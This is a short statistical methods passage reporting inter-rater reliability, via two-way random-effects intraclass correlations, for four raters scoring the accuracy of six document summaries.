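> Four raters independently scored the accuracy of the same six summaries, each of a different document, from 1 to 10. No ratings were missing. The median score was 6 (range 1 to 10), and the raters' averages ranged from 2.5 to 7.7. We estimated reliability with a two-way random-effects model for absolute agreement. It was 0.29 for one rater (ICC(2,1), 95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.76) and 0.62 for the mean of four raters (ICC(2,4), 95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.93). The intervals use Satterthwaite's approximation. The estimated variances were 2.56 for summaries, 5.24 for raters and 1.02 for the residual. We used the R package psych, version [number].
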